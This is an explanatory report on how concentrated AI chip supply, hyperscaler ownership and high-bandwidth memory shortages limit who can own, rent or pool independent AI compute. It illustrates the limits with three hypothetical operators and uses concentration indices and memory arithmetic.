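# How concentrated AI chip supply affects who can run independent AI compute

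## What is independent AI compute?

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic these models require, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend line. Independent AI compute is computing power whose operator can decide what to run without approval from a hyperscaler, a rival AI developer or a state. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-centre owners, which in this report are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

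Anyone can copy a published algorithm or trained model at almost no cost, but two people can't use the same processing capacity at the same time. Whoever holds a chip can also keep others from using it, a property that Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) call excludability in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. There are two established ways to get access to chips: having your own or renting time on someone else's. A few groups are trying a third, in which many owners pool their chips over the internet.

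### From design to a running job

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the leading American chip designers, do not manufacture their own AI chips. Their engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, reports that three suppliers hold 74% of the market for this software. The finished design goes to TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, which prints it on silicon wafers with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines.

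The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data much faster than ordinary memory can. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply HBM. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and HBM in one unit. TSMC does about 90% of this work too, by Akimitsu's figures. Its version, called CoWoS, places the parts side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

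Buyers of finished chips don't deal directly with most of these companies, but shortages at those companies still delay their orders. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the main shortage in late 2024 and early 2025 was in packaging, when the four American designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. The main shortage then shifted to memory, where Epoch expects it to last through 2027.

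Server makers then build the chips into machines, often eight to a machine. The *Business* section of Nvidia's annual report lists equipment manufacturers, system integrators and distributors among the company's direct customers. Many of the manufacturers are Taiwanese, but Nvidia's *Segment Information* attributes an estimated 76% of data-centre revenue from Taiwan-based customers in fiscal year 2026 to end customers in the United States and Europe. A laboratory that wants a single server will therefore usually deal with a server maker or a reseller, and Nvidia may never know who the buyer is.

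The chips end up in a data centre, which supplies power, cooling and network links. Its owner or tenant may be a hyperscaler, a university, an AI developer or a neocloud, meaning a smaller cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. A user sends code and data over the network, the chips run the code, and the results come back the same way. Whoever configures the network therefore controls whether the user's code reaches the chips.

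### Training and serving

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, software feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the text runs out. Serving, also called inference, uses the parameters to answer requests without changing them.

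A rule of thumb puts the cost of training at about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). By the rule, that took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ operations. An H100, Nvidia's 2022 data-centre chip, peaks near 10¹⁵ operations a second and might sustain 40% of that. At that rate, one H100 would need about 38 years to train the model, eight would need close to five years, and 1,000 would need about two weeks.

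Covenant-72B is not a frontier model either. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the largest training runs. A run of that size would take the same 1,000 chips almost eight years.

The two-week figure also depends on the 1,000 chips working almost like one machine. In conventional training, the chips exchange results at every step, so developers put them in the same building and connect them with very fast links. Nvidia advertises systems in which hundreds of thousands of GPUs work as a single computer. Covenant-72B was trained over ordinary internet connections, but training this way requires special methods to reduce the amount of data exchanged.

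Serving a model is easier for a small operator than training one. It takes about two operations per parameter for each token, instead of the six that training takes, and the first obstacle is usually memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 72-billion-parameter model fill 144 gigabytes, which is slightly more than the 141 gigabytes on an Nvidia H200 and half of the 288 on a B300. Storing each parameter less precisely reduces the total. Separate copies of a model don't need to communicate, so an operator can start with one and add chips as users arrive.

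The number of chips needed to serve a model depends largely on demand. Sastry and colleagues estimated in early 2024 that one copy of a large trained model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, while a model in heavy demand needs thousands. They also judged that most AI compute already went to inference, citing an older estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. Many groups outside the large companies can serve an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but far fewer could have trained it.

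### Three forms of independence

Every operator of AI compute depends on others. Whether the hardware is owned, rented or pooled affects who can deny an operator compute before the work begins and who can stop the work once it is running.

#### Owned hardware

Most refusals happen when a buyer tries to purchase chips. A chip seller or distributor may put larger customers first, and a government may forbid the sale. In 2022, the US government began barring sales of top-end AI chips to China and several other countries that it regards as security risks. Smugglers evade these controls, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. However, a university or small company that obeys the law cannot buy the chips if the export licence is refused.

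The owner of an AI chip is in a strong position once it has been delivered. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia maintains that its GPUs have no remote shutdown mechanism and never should. The company has a commercial reason to say this, since foreign customers would hesitate to buy a chip that an American firm could disable. It has also opposed proposals to require such a mechanism.

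The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would introduce a milder form of supervision. It would require a way to check where advanced chips are, through inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a congressman's account that Nvidia staff told him they could build this. The text that Rehman quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) covers chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, so it would affect a laboratory in Toronto but not one in Ohio. Location checks would not stop a chip from working, but they would let a state keep track of hardware after allowing its export. Congress had not decided by early December 2026, when the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip-export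 bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

#### Hardware rented from a seller with no stake in the work

A company that rents chips never gains physical control of them. Any cloud company, whether a neocloud or Amazon, can decline a customer, end a contract or cut a connection within minutes, but some have more motive to do so than others. Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that most major developers of large models were either subsidiaries of hyperscalers or had entered into computing partnerships with them. If a start-up's model competes with Google's and the start-up rents its chips from Google Cloud, its supplier is also its competitor. Google may never cut it off, but the start-up cannot remove Google's ability to do so.

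A seller that only rents out chips has less reason to care what its customers build. It may still have a stake through its investors or largest customers, which a small customer can seldom examine. A customer that rents chips is independent to the extent that it can switch sellers, so it has much more independence when several sellers have free capacity than when all of them are full.

Governments can also act against operators who rent compute by going through their cloud provider. The 2023 executive order sought identity checks on foreign customers who rented very large amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues discuss going further by letting regulators ask a cloud company to shut down a harmful system and identify whoever deployed it. There may be good reasons for such a power, but it would expose operators who rent chips in a way that it would not expose those who own their servers,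 or at least not as quickly.

#### Hardware pooled in an open network

Covenant-72B is the clearest case so far. Earlier internet-wide runs, such as INTELLECT-1, which used up to 112 H100s, accepted only participants whom the organisers had approved. Lidin and colleagues made their run permissionless, meaning that anyone who met the technical requirements could join without approval.

Participants' work still had to pass a selection process. In every round, each participant, or peer, trains on its assigned data and uploads a compressed update to the model. Software called a validator tests samples of these updates to see whether each one improves the model's predictions, then selects which updates to use. A peer whose update helps more on random data than on its assigned data gets a negative score, since it has probably copied someone else's work. The organisers also kept slightly more peers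 active than each round used, so that spares could fill in for dropouts, which meant that an honest peer could do the work and have its update left out.

The validator relied on two services that the peers did not control. Updates travelled through storage run by Cloudflare, a large internet company, and coordination ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own token. In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused the Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network in practice and of suspending the token payments to Covenant's projects, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves replied that he has no power to suspend payments, and that he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant's projects, which changed the payments just as anyone's trades would, according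 to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He did not answer the charge that he effectively controls the three-person group that manages upgrades. Even if his account is correct, a wealthy holder can cut a project's income by selling, which is close to having the power to shut down a project that pays its contributors out of that income.

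Pooling also gives some participants more independence than others. The organiser of a training run chooses the model and the data, and uses chips it does not own. Contributors can disconnect their chips but have no say in what the shared model learns.

A run can be open to anyone and still be too expensive for most people to join. Lidin and colleagues describe participation in their run as fully democratised, and nobody needed permission to join. But they expected each peer to bring at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are current data-centre chips, so very few people could have taken part.

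### Three operators

The rest of this report uses three imaginary operators as test cases: a volunteer with one consumer graphics card, a university group with eight AI chips, and a start-up that needs 1,000 AI chips.

The volunteer buys the card in a shop and needs almost nobody's permission to use it. The American export rules of 2022 and 2023 made exceptions for consumer-grade chips, and no cloud company controls access to the card. Nvidia expects more people to run AI applications on their own PCs, citing privacy and cost among the reasons. But no consumer card has close to the 144 gigabytes of memory that a model of Covenant-72B's size takes up at two bytes per parameter, so the volunteer can serve only small or heavily compressed models and could not have been a peer in the Covenant run.

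The university group has one server. If its chips are H200 class or better, it can serve a 72-billion-parameter model to the group's own researchers with memory to spare. The group can also adapt existing models to new purposes, but training a model of that size from scratch would take it many years. It depends on others mainly when buying the server, for the price, the delivery time and, in some countries, an export licence. If the chips were B200s, the server would just have met Covenant's minimum, but the group would have had to lend out the whole machine.

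The start-up is the most exposed. An eight-chip Nvidia server of the H100 generation draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 chips need 125 servers and roughly 1.3 megawatts before cooling and networking, which is more than any office can spare. If the start-up buys its chips, it will probably have to rent space in a data centre. If it rents them, it needs a cloud company with 1,000 linked chips free at the same time. It also competes with the world's largest buyers for the same hardware. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets were waiting months or years for large orders.

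## Who owns AI chips, and how concentrated is their supply?

The five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that they held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together held just over 5%.

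A customer who rents from one of the five needs its approval, so that compute is not independent. The other 29% is therefore an upper limit on independent compute in data centres, and the real amount is lower because some of the remaining owners are AI developers themselves or answer to a state.

The estimate stops at the end of 2025 because Epoch's data for early 2026 was not yet final, and it is hard to tell which way the share has moved since. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google TPUs with the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is a tenth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. But Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs directly to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic, so Google may not own all of them.

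### How the estimate works

No public register lists the owners of AI chips, so Epoch estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei have delivered since 2022 and then assigns them to owners. It bases the delivery estimates mainly on the designers' revenue and typical prices. Chips that hyperscalers design for themselves are simple to assign, with TPUs going to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon. Epoch assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the world's AI compute, are harder to assign.

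Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against each company's reported spending on buildings and equipment. For most of 2025, it estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google 9% each, and Oracle 7% or 8%.

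Hyperscalers also pay 5–10% less for Nvidia servers than neoclouds do, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. If hyperscalers make up half the market and get 10% off, the average price is 95% of the full price, so each dollar they spend buys 0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06 times as many chips as it would at the average price. With a 5% discount, the factor is about 1.03. This hardly changes the ownership figures, but neoclouds start with higher costs than the hyperscalers they compete with.

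Epoch then converts every chip into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Peak speed doesn't account for memory or software, so two operators with the same total may get quite different amounts of work done.

Epoch AI has already corrected its estimate once. In April 2026, it found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "other" category, which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. An early version of the finding put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from roughly 60%. The two versions differ by about four points for the end of 2025, half the reported eight-point rise. The early 2024 figure is also uncertain because Epoch's data leaves out most TPUs from before 2023. Including them would raise Google's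 early share and make the rise smaller. Errors of this size would not change the finding that the five companies own a clear majority, but the speed of the increase is much less certain.

### Share and amount

Owners outside the five companies gained compute even as their share of it fell. Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures add up to about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of March 2024, and these owners' 37% came to about 0.9 million. By the end of 2025, total sales had reached roughly 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and their 29% came to about 5.8 million. Their holdings had grown about sixfold in 21 months, while the five companies' holdings had grown about ninefold, from 1.6 million to 14.2 million. The total for 2024 is probably a little too high because Epoch AI later cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 shipments,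 but those chips made up only about 3% of it.

Epoch's separate estimates give a rough picture of who held the 5.8 million:

| Owner outside the five hyperscalers, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, the largest neocloud | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI, an AI developer now part of SpaceX | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | about 1 million | 5% |
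| Buyers of chips smuggled into China | 0.66 million (0.29–1.6 million) | 3% |
| Tesla (September 2025) | 0.12 million | under 1% |
| Everyone else | about 2.6 million | 13% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the others, and it could be from 1.7 to 3.0 million depending on how much smugglers moved. Epoch has no full breakdown of it, but neoclouds, of which there are at least dozens, may own most of it. It also includes chips in many "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States promote but companies usually own. Nvidia attributes 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to such projects.

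CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If the estimate refers to computing power, those 15 together have less than 0.85 million H100-equivalents, and most of the last row belongs to smaller sellers, Asian clouds and owners that Epoch cannot name. A start-up looking for an independent seller would therefore find one very large neocloud and a long list of small ones, many of which may not have 1,000 linked chips to rent.

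The start-up's main problem is that other tenants have usually rented the chips already. CoreWeave rents chips to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Microsoft rents from neoclouds to serve its own customers, so hyperscalers and leading AI developers also use part of the 29%. Physical scarcity matters less, because the start-up's 1,000 H100s would be about 0.04% of the compute in the last row, and the university group's eight chips would be a negligible share. These figures exclude the volunteer's graphics card because Epoch counts data-centre chips.

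Location also matters to operators that want their compute under their own country's laws. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, based on customs records and domestic production, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and about 18% in all other countries combined. The US share is close to the hyperscalers' 71%, but the two figures cover different sets of chips, because hyperscalers also build data centres abroad and many other companies own chips in the United States.

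### Owning and using

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a chip that Anthropic rents from Amazon as Amazon's. Ownership figures therefore show who can refuse a customer, but not how much compute is left for other customers, because they don't show who is using the chips.

In May 2026, Epoch AI tentatively estimated that five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was the easiest to estimate because the company had disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts of power, which Epoch converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The Google and Meta laboratories were much harder to estimate. The two companies together owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but they used much of it to serve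 cloud customers or to select the posts and advertisements people see. Epoch's first guess was that each laboratory got roughly half of its parent company's compute.

The result also depends on how long chips take to install. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if chips start work three months after their sale, but only 12 million if they take six months. The median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) add up to 6.1 million for the five developers, which is 38% of the larger total and 51% of the smaller one. The 51% figure is probably too high, since slower installation would also leave the Google and Meta laboratories with fewer working chips. The best estimate of the five developers' share is therefore still less than half, though only slightly less if installation is slow.

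Epoch's list of likely uses for the rest of the compute includes smaller language-model developers, companies serving open-weight models, image and video generation, biology, robotics and recommendation systems. A start-up looking for chips may therefore be bidding against companies that use them for recommendation systems, such as the one behind Instagram's feed.

OpenAI and Anthropic could also take up much more of the total within a few years. Epoch illustrates this with two laboratories that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple what they have every year, while the world total triples. Their share after *t* years is then:

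share = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The laboratories' share of the world's AI compute would double to about 40% in two and a half years and pass 80% within five. Epoch calls the calculation naive, and the result is sensitive to the difference in growth rates. If the laboratories grew 20% faster than the world instead of 33%, their share would be about 50% after five years.

Even in the original version, users other than the two laboratories would end up with far more compute than they have today. If the world total tripled every year, it would grow 243-fold in five years, and a fifth of that would be about 60 times what the other users had at the start. But Epoch doubts that such growth could last without an economic transformation, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. The other users would lose compute in absolute terms only if the total grew slowly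 while the two laboratories kept expanding quickly.

Anthropic's spending on compute is still growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch's November 2026 figures, while the computing power of new chips sold is growing about 2.5-fold. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or a twentieth of all the compute outside the five hyperscalers. Epoch thinks the two laboratories are the most likely cause of 2026's tight supply and of a rise of about 30% in hourly GPU rental prices, which every smaller customer also has to pay.

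### Scoring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). To calculate it, they square each company's percentage share of a market and add up the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage market shares. If four companies each have 25% of the AI chip market, the index is 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it is 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is four in the first market and 1.9 in the second. A buyer in the second market can still choose among four sellers, but competition between them may be closer to that between two. American competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its index is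 above 1,800, which corresponds to between five and six equal-sized companies.

Ownership of AI chips falls below the threshold for a highly concentrated market, even though five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute. Google has about 25%, Meta has about 11%, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together have roughly 35%. However those three divide their share, the concentration score is between about 1,200 and 1,500, as long as none of them is larger than Google and the remaining owners are small.

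The scores are much higher further up the supply chain, where companies make the chips. Akimitsu calculated them layer by layer, as of July 2026:

| Layer | Largest shares | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% for the top provider | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% for the top three | 2,030 | 4.9 |
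| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% for the top supplier | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% for TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% for ASML | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

The model and cloud scores rest on the loosest data. Akimitsu took model usage from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, so the figure leaves out people who go directly to ChatGPT or Gemini. The cloud score uses revenue from all cloud infrastructure, including ordinary storage and web hosting, rather than installed AI chips.

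The packaging score is 90², or 8,100. Akimitsu squares only the shares of named companies and treats the rest of the market as many tiny ones, which makes each score a minimum. If a single company did the other 10% of packaging, the score would rise only to 8,200.

Akimitsu estimates that one company supplies about 86% of AI chips, but gives no score for them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts Nvidia's share of computing capacity at just over 66%. Nvidia alone would add about 7,400 points to the index at the higher share and 4,400 at the lower. The shares may differ partly because the sources define the market differently. Epoch includes TPUs, which Google has used mainly in its own data centres. The university group wants to buy a server and keep it, so a chip that Google will only rent out is no substitute, and the higher share is probably closer to what the group faces.

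Concentrated supply of an input can affect chip buyers through price or availability. Akimitsu shows that the effect on price depends on the input's share of the product's cost. If an input accounts for 1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price makes the chip about 1% more expensive. China produces about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, but each chip uses so little that the price hardly matters. The danger is that China stops selling it. High-bandwidth memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip, according to Epoch, so rising memory prices can shut out small buyers long before the memory runs out.

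### Counting business ties

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) applied the same index to business relationships and found far lower scores. The researchers searched the web month by month, going back to November 2022, for deals and partnerships involving 36 developers of AI models. A language model then extracted the relationships from more than 13,000 documents. When the researchers checked 50 of the relationships against their sources, 45 were correct in every detail examined, one had the wrong status, and four could no longer be checked.

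They calculated each company's share of all reported ties between companies and squared those shares. On the 10,000-point scale, the whole network scores 200, AI models score 360, and compute and hardware score 540. The hardware score corresponds to about 18 equal companies, whereas Akimitsu's scores for individual chipmaking steps correspond to between one and five.

Two choices explain most of the gap. The count of ties gives a trial project the same weight as a supply contract worth billions. The hardware category also combines 740 companies that do different things, while Akimitsu looks at one production step at a time. TSMC, for example, makes nearly all leading AI chips, but when Cen and colleagues sorted companies into clusters and counted each company's links to other clusters, TSMC had only 27 in AI compute, against 165 for Nvidia. A manufacturer with a few very large customers has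 few ties, even if none of those customers could replace it. The researchers expect that weighting companies by revenue would give higher scores.

Like Akimitsu, Cen and colleagues find that hardware is more concentrated than models. The busiest tenth of companies have about 86% of hardware ties. They also conclude that concentration in the network is rising, but their evidence on this is mixed. The top tenth's share of ties has risen, but so has the number of equal companies that would produce the same concentration, which on its own would mean that concentration is falling. Both can happen at once if many companies with only one or two deals join the network, since the top tenth then contains more companies.

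These data are little help in judging whether a university can get a server, because a purchase from a reseller rarely makes the news. They are more useful to the start-up, which can look up a neocloud's reported investors and large customers in the public dataset before signing a contract, and check whether the neocloud has ties to one of the start-up's competitors.

### Concentration and market power

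A high concentration score does not prove that a seller can dictate terms. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, because it can rise when an efficient company wins customers fairly. Akimitsu also cites Steven Berry and two other economists, who warn against inferring market power directly from the number and size of sellers and call for studies of each industry.

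A dominant seller may also face powerful buyers. Hyperscalers get a discount of 5–10% from Nvidia, even though it has most of the market. Start-ups and university groups buy from Nvidia without that bargaining power, so the same concentration score can mean different things for large and small buyers.

Akimitsu responds to these warnings by arguing that the layers in question are single steps with few or no substitutes. This is convincing for lithography, where chipmakers have no alternative to ASML's machines, and for most advanced packaging. It is less convincing for cloud services, where customers can move their work to another company with spare capacity.

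The index does not measure spare capacity. The score would stay the same if every cloud company doubled its stock of chips, or if they were all fully booked. In *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on new AI data centres in 2026 and warns that rising costs could price out researchers. A university group could be priced out even if dozens of companies were competing to sell to it.

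Scores for separate layers also don't show when a company works in several of them. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides the industry into computing hardware, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. In the early 2000s, the largest listed American AI companies each worked in two of these layers on average, and they now work in three or four. This vertical integration, in which one company owns several successive steps, can reduce costs and speed up innovation, but it can also give the company control over inputs that new competitors need. Cloud services and models both score below 1,800, but neither score shows that a start-up competing with Google's models may also rent from Google Cloud.

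## How does high-bandwidth memory limit who can train and serve models?

How much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) an AI chip has, and how fast the chip can read it, determine which models an operator can use on its existing hardware. Memory makers also can't produce enough HBM to meet demand, which limits how many new AI chips anyone can buy.

### How HBM works

An AI chip can only do arithmetic on numbers that have reached its processor, which can hold only a small fraction of a large model at a time. The main cache of an Nvidia H100 holds 50 megabytes. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, nearly 3,000 times as much, so the chip has to keep fetching parameters from separate memory.

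HBM is a type of DRAM, the working memory in laptops, phones and servers. Manufacturers stack eight or twelve thin DRAM chips and connect them with thousands of vertical wires that run through the silicon. HBM is fast mostly because it has so many connections to the processor. A module of ordinary PC memory transfers 64 bits at a time, while a stack of HBM3E transfers 1,024 and a stack of HBM4, the newest generation, transfers 2,048. A circuit board has no space for so many wires, so HBM needs advanced packaging, which puts the stacks within millimetres of the processor.

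An Nvidia H200 has six HBM3E stacks and can read 4,800 gigabytes a second. A typical desktop PC with DDR5, the current generation of ordinary memory, reads about 90.

### The speed limit on generated text

A language model generates text one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to read all the parameters that the model uses. When a chip serves one user, this reading takes much longer than the arithmetic. The speed limit for a single stream of text is therefore:

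tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The table applies this rule to a 70-billion-parameter model, first at two bytes per parameter and then compressed to half a byte.

| Hardware and memory type | Capacity | Bandwidth | Limit at 140 GB per token | Limit at 35 GB per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300, HBM | 288 GB | 8,000 GB/s | 57 tokens/s | 229 tokens/s |
| Nvidia H200, HBM | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 34 tokens/s | 137 tokens/s |
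| Nvidia RTX 5090, graphics memory | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 13 tokens/s, but the model doesn't fit | 51 tokens/s, but the model doesn't fit |
| Desktop PC, ordinary DDR5 | often 32–128 GB | 90 GB/s | 0.6 tokens/s, if the model fits | 2.6 tokens/s |

The volunteer's problem is mostly memory capacity. An RTX 5090, a top consumer graphics card, would be fast enough for the compressed model, but its memory is 3 gigabytes too small. The volunteer could keep 28 gigabytes of the model on the card and the other 7 in the PC's ordinary memory. For each token, reading the part on the card would take about 16 milliseconds and reading the part in ordinary memory about 78. This would limit the speed to about 11 tokens a second, compared with 51 if the whole model fit on the card.

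Model designers can reduce the number of bytes a chip reads for each token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters per token. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 117 billion parameters but uses about 5 billion for each token. At half a byte per parameter, the chip reads roughly 2.5 gigabytes per token, so even a desktop PC's ordinary memory would allow about 35 tokens a second. The PC would still need around 60 gigabytes to store the whole model. Operators can also have a small model predict several tokens ahead and the large model check them all while reading its parameters only once, which can make a stream faster than the limit in the table.

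Larger services can get more text from each chip because they serve many users at once. At two bytes per parameter, an H200 serving one user produces at most 34 tokens a second, although its arithmetic units could handle about 7,000. Over 99% of its arithmetic capacity is idle, so a chip with faster arithmetic would not help a small operator catch up. If 200 people use the model at once, the chip can read each parameter once and apply it to all 200 streams, producing up to 200 times as much text per read.

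Each conversation also takes up memory, because the chip stores intermediate results for every earlier token. With Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a conversation of 8,000 tokens needs about 2.6 gigabytes. A single H200 would have only 1 gigabyte left after loading the model. The university group's eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes in total, enough for one copy of the model and about 370 such conversations. If only five researchers use them, each answer costs the group far more than it would cost a busy commercial service.

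### Memory for training

Standard training requires about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, eight times as much as serving a model at two bytes per parameter. Two bytes hold the parameter and two hold its gradient, which training uses to adjust it. Another four hold a more precise copy of the parameter, so that very small adjustments aren't lost to rounding. The last eight hold two running averages that Adam, the usual optimisation method, uses to steady the adjustments.

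A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes before activations, the intermediate results the chips store while processing the training text. The university group's eight H200s would have 8 gigabytes left for activations, which is too little. Eight B300s have 2,304 gigabytes and could hold everything, although training from scratch would still take years. The group needs less memory if it freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters, because the frozen parameters need no gradients or averages. Two H200s would then usually be enough to adapt the model to a new task.

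By the same rule, the volunteer's 32-gigabyte card can fully train a model of at most 2 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because activations also use memory. The start-up's difficulty is getting its 1,000 H100s. Memory capacity is hardly a problem, since the chips have 80,000 gigabytes of HBM in total and the 70-billion-parameter model would need 1.4% of that at 16 bytes per parameter.

### Where chip production gets stuck

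Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging capacity but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Its more detailed calculation puts the shares slightly lower, at about 90% of HBM, 87% of CoWoS and 10% of the wafers.

Chip designers don't report how much memory they use, so Epoch starts from its estimates of their chip sales and adds chips that they had made but not sold. It then counts the memory and packaging about eight weeks before the sale, when the factory would have used them. For memory, the calculation is:

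HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ share of chips that survive packaging

Dividing by the packaging yield accounts for memory that manufacturers throw away when packaging fails. If a designer paid $15 per gigabyte and lost 5% of its chips in packaging, it would spend about $4.5 billion on HBM to produce 1 million working B300s.

Epoch also needs the size of the whole market. For HBM, it divides a memory maker's revenue by its estimated market share and checks the annual total against Micron's figure of $35 billion for 2025. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch relies on analysts' reports, which suggest that capacity nearly doubled during 2025. For processor wafers, Epoch divides TSMC's revenue from its most advanced processes by the price of a wafer and adds about a tenth for other manufacturers.

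AI chip designers buy 90% of the output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging, but only 12% of advanced processor wafers. Phones, PCs and networking equipment use most of the wafers, so an AI chip designer that wants more can outbid a phone maker. HBM and CoWoS have almost no other users, so AI chip designers as a group can get more only if someone builds more capacity.

The four designers' share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, partly because American export controls had cut off Chinese buyers. This high share does not prove that there is a shortage, because Epoch measures HBM use against HBM sales, so idle memory factories would not affect it. For CoWoS packaging, Epoch measures use against TSMC's capacity, so idle lines would lower the designers' share. That share fell from 99% in the first quarter of 2025 to about 85% for the rest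 of the year, as the packaging shortage eased. Better evidence of an HBM shortage is that SK Hynix and Micron had sold their entire output for the year.

Other buyers got less HBM even as the market grew. Epoch estimates that the four designers spent $12.1 billion on HBM in 2024 and $31.5 billion in 2025, while the whole market grew from about $18 billion to $35 billion. The remainder fell by about 40%, from $5.9 billion to $3.5 billion. This figure is rough because it combines the errors in the other estimates, and because Chinese companies stockpiled HBM in late 2024 before the controls took effect.

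Nvidia used 69% of the world's HBM in 2025, up from 46% a year earlier. This is not entirely bad for the university group and the start-up, because they get their HBM inside finished chips, mostly Nvidia's, and Nvidia sells to many kinds of customer. It most directly affects smaller chip designers that might have competed with Nvidia. Without HBM, they can't offer the university group or the start-up an alternative of the same type.

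### Memory's share of the cost

Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the four designers' spending on chip components in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. The rise is clear even allowing for error in the memory cost, which gives ranges of 48–56% and 60–67%. These ranges overlap only if Epoch also assumes that every other component cost is wrong in the opposite direction from the memory cost.

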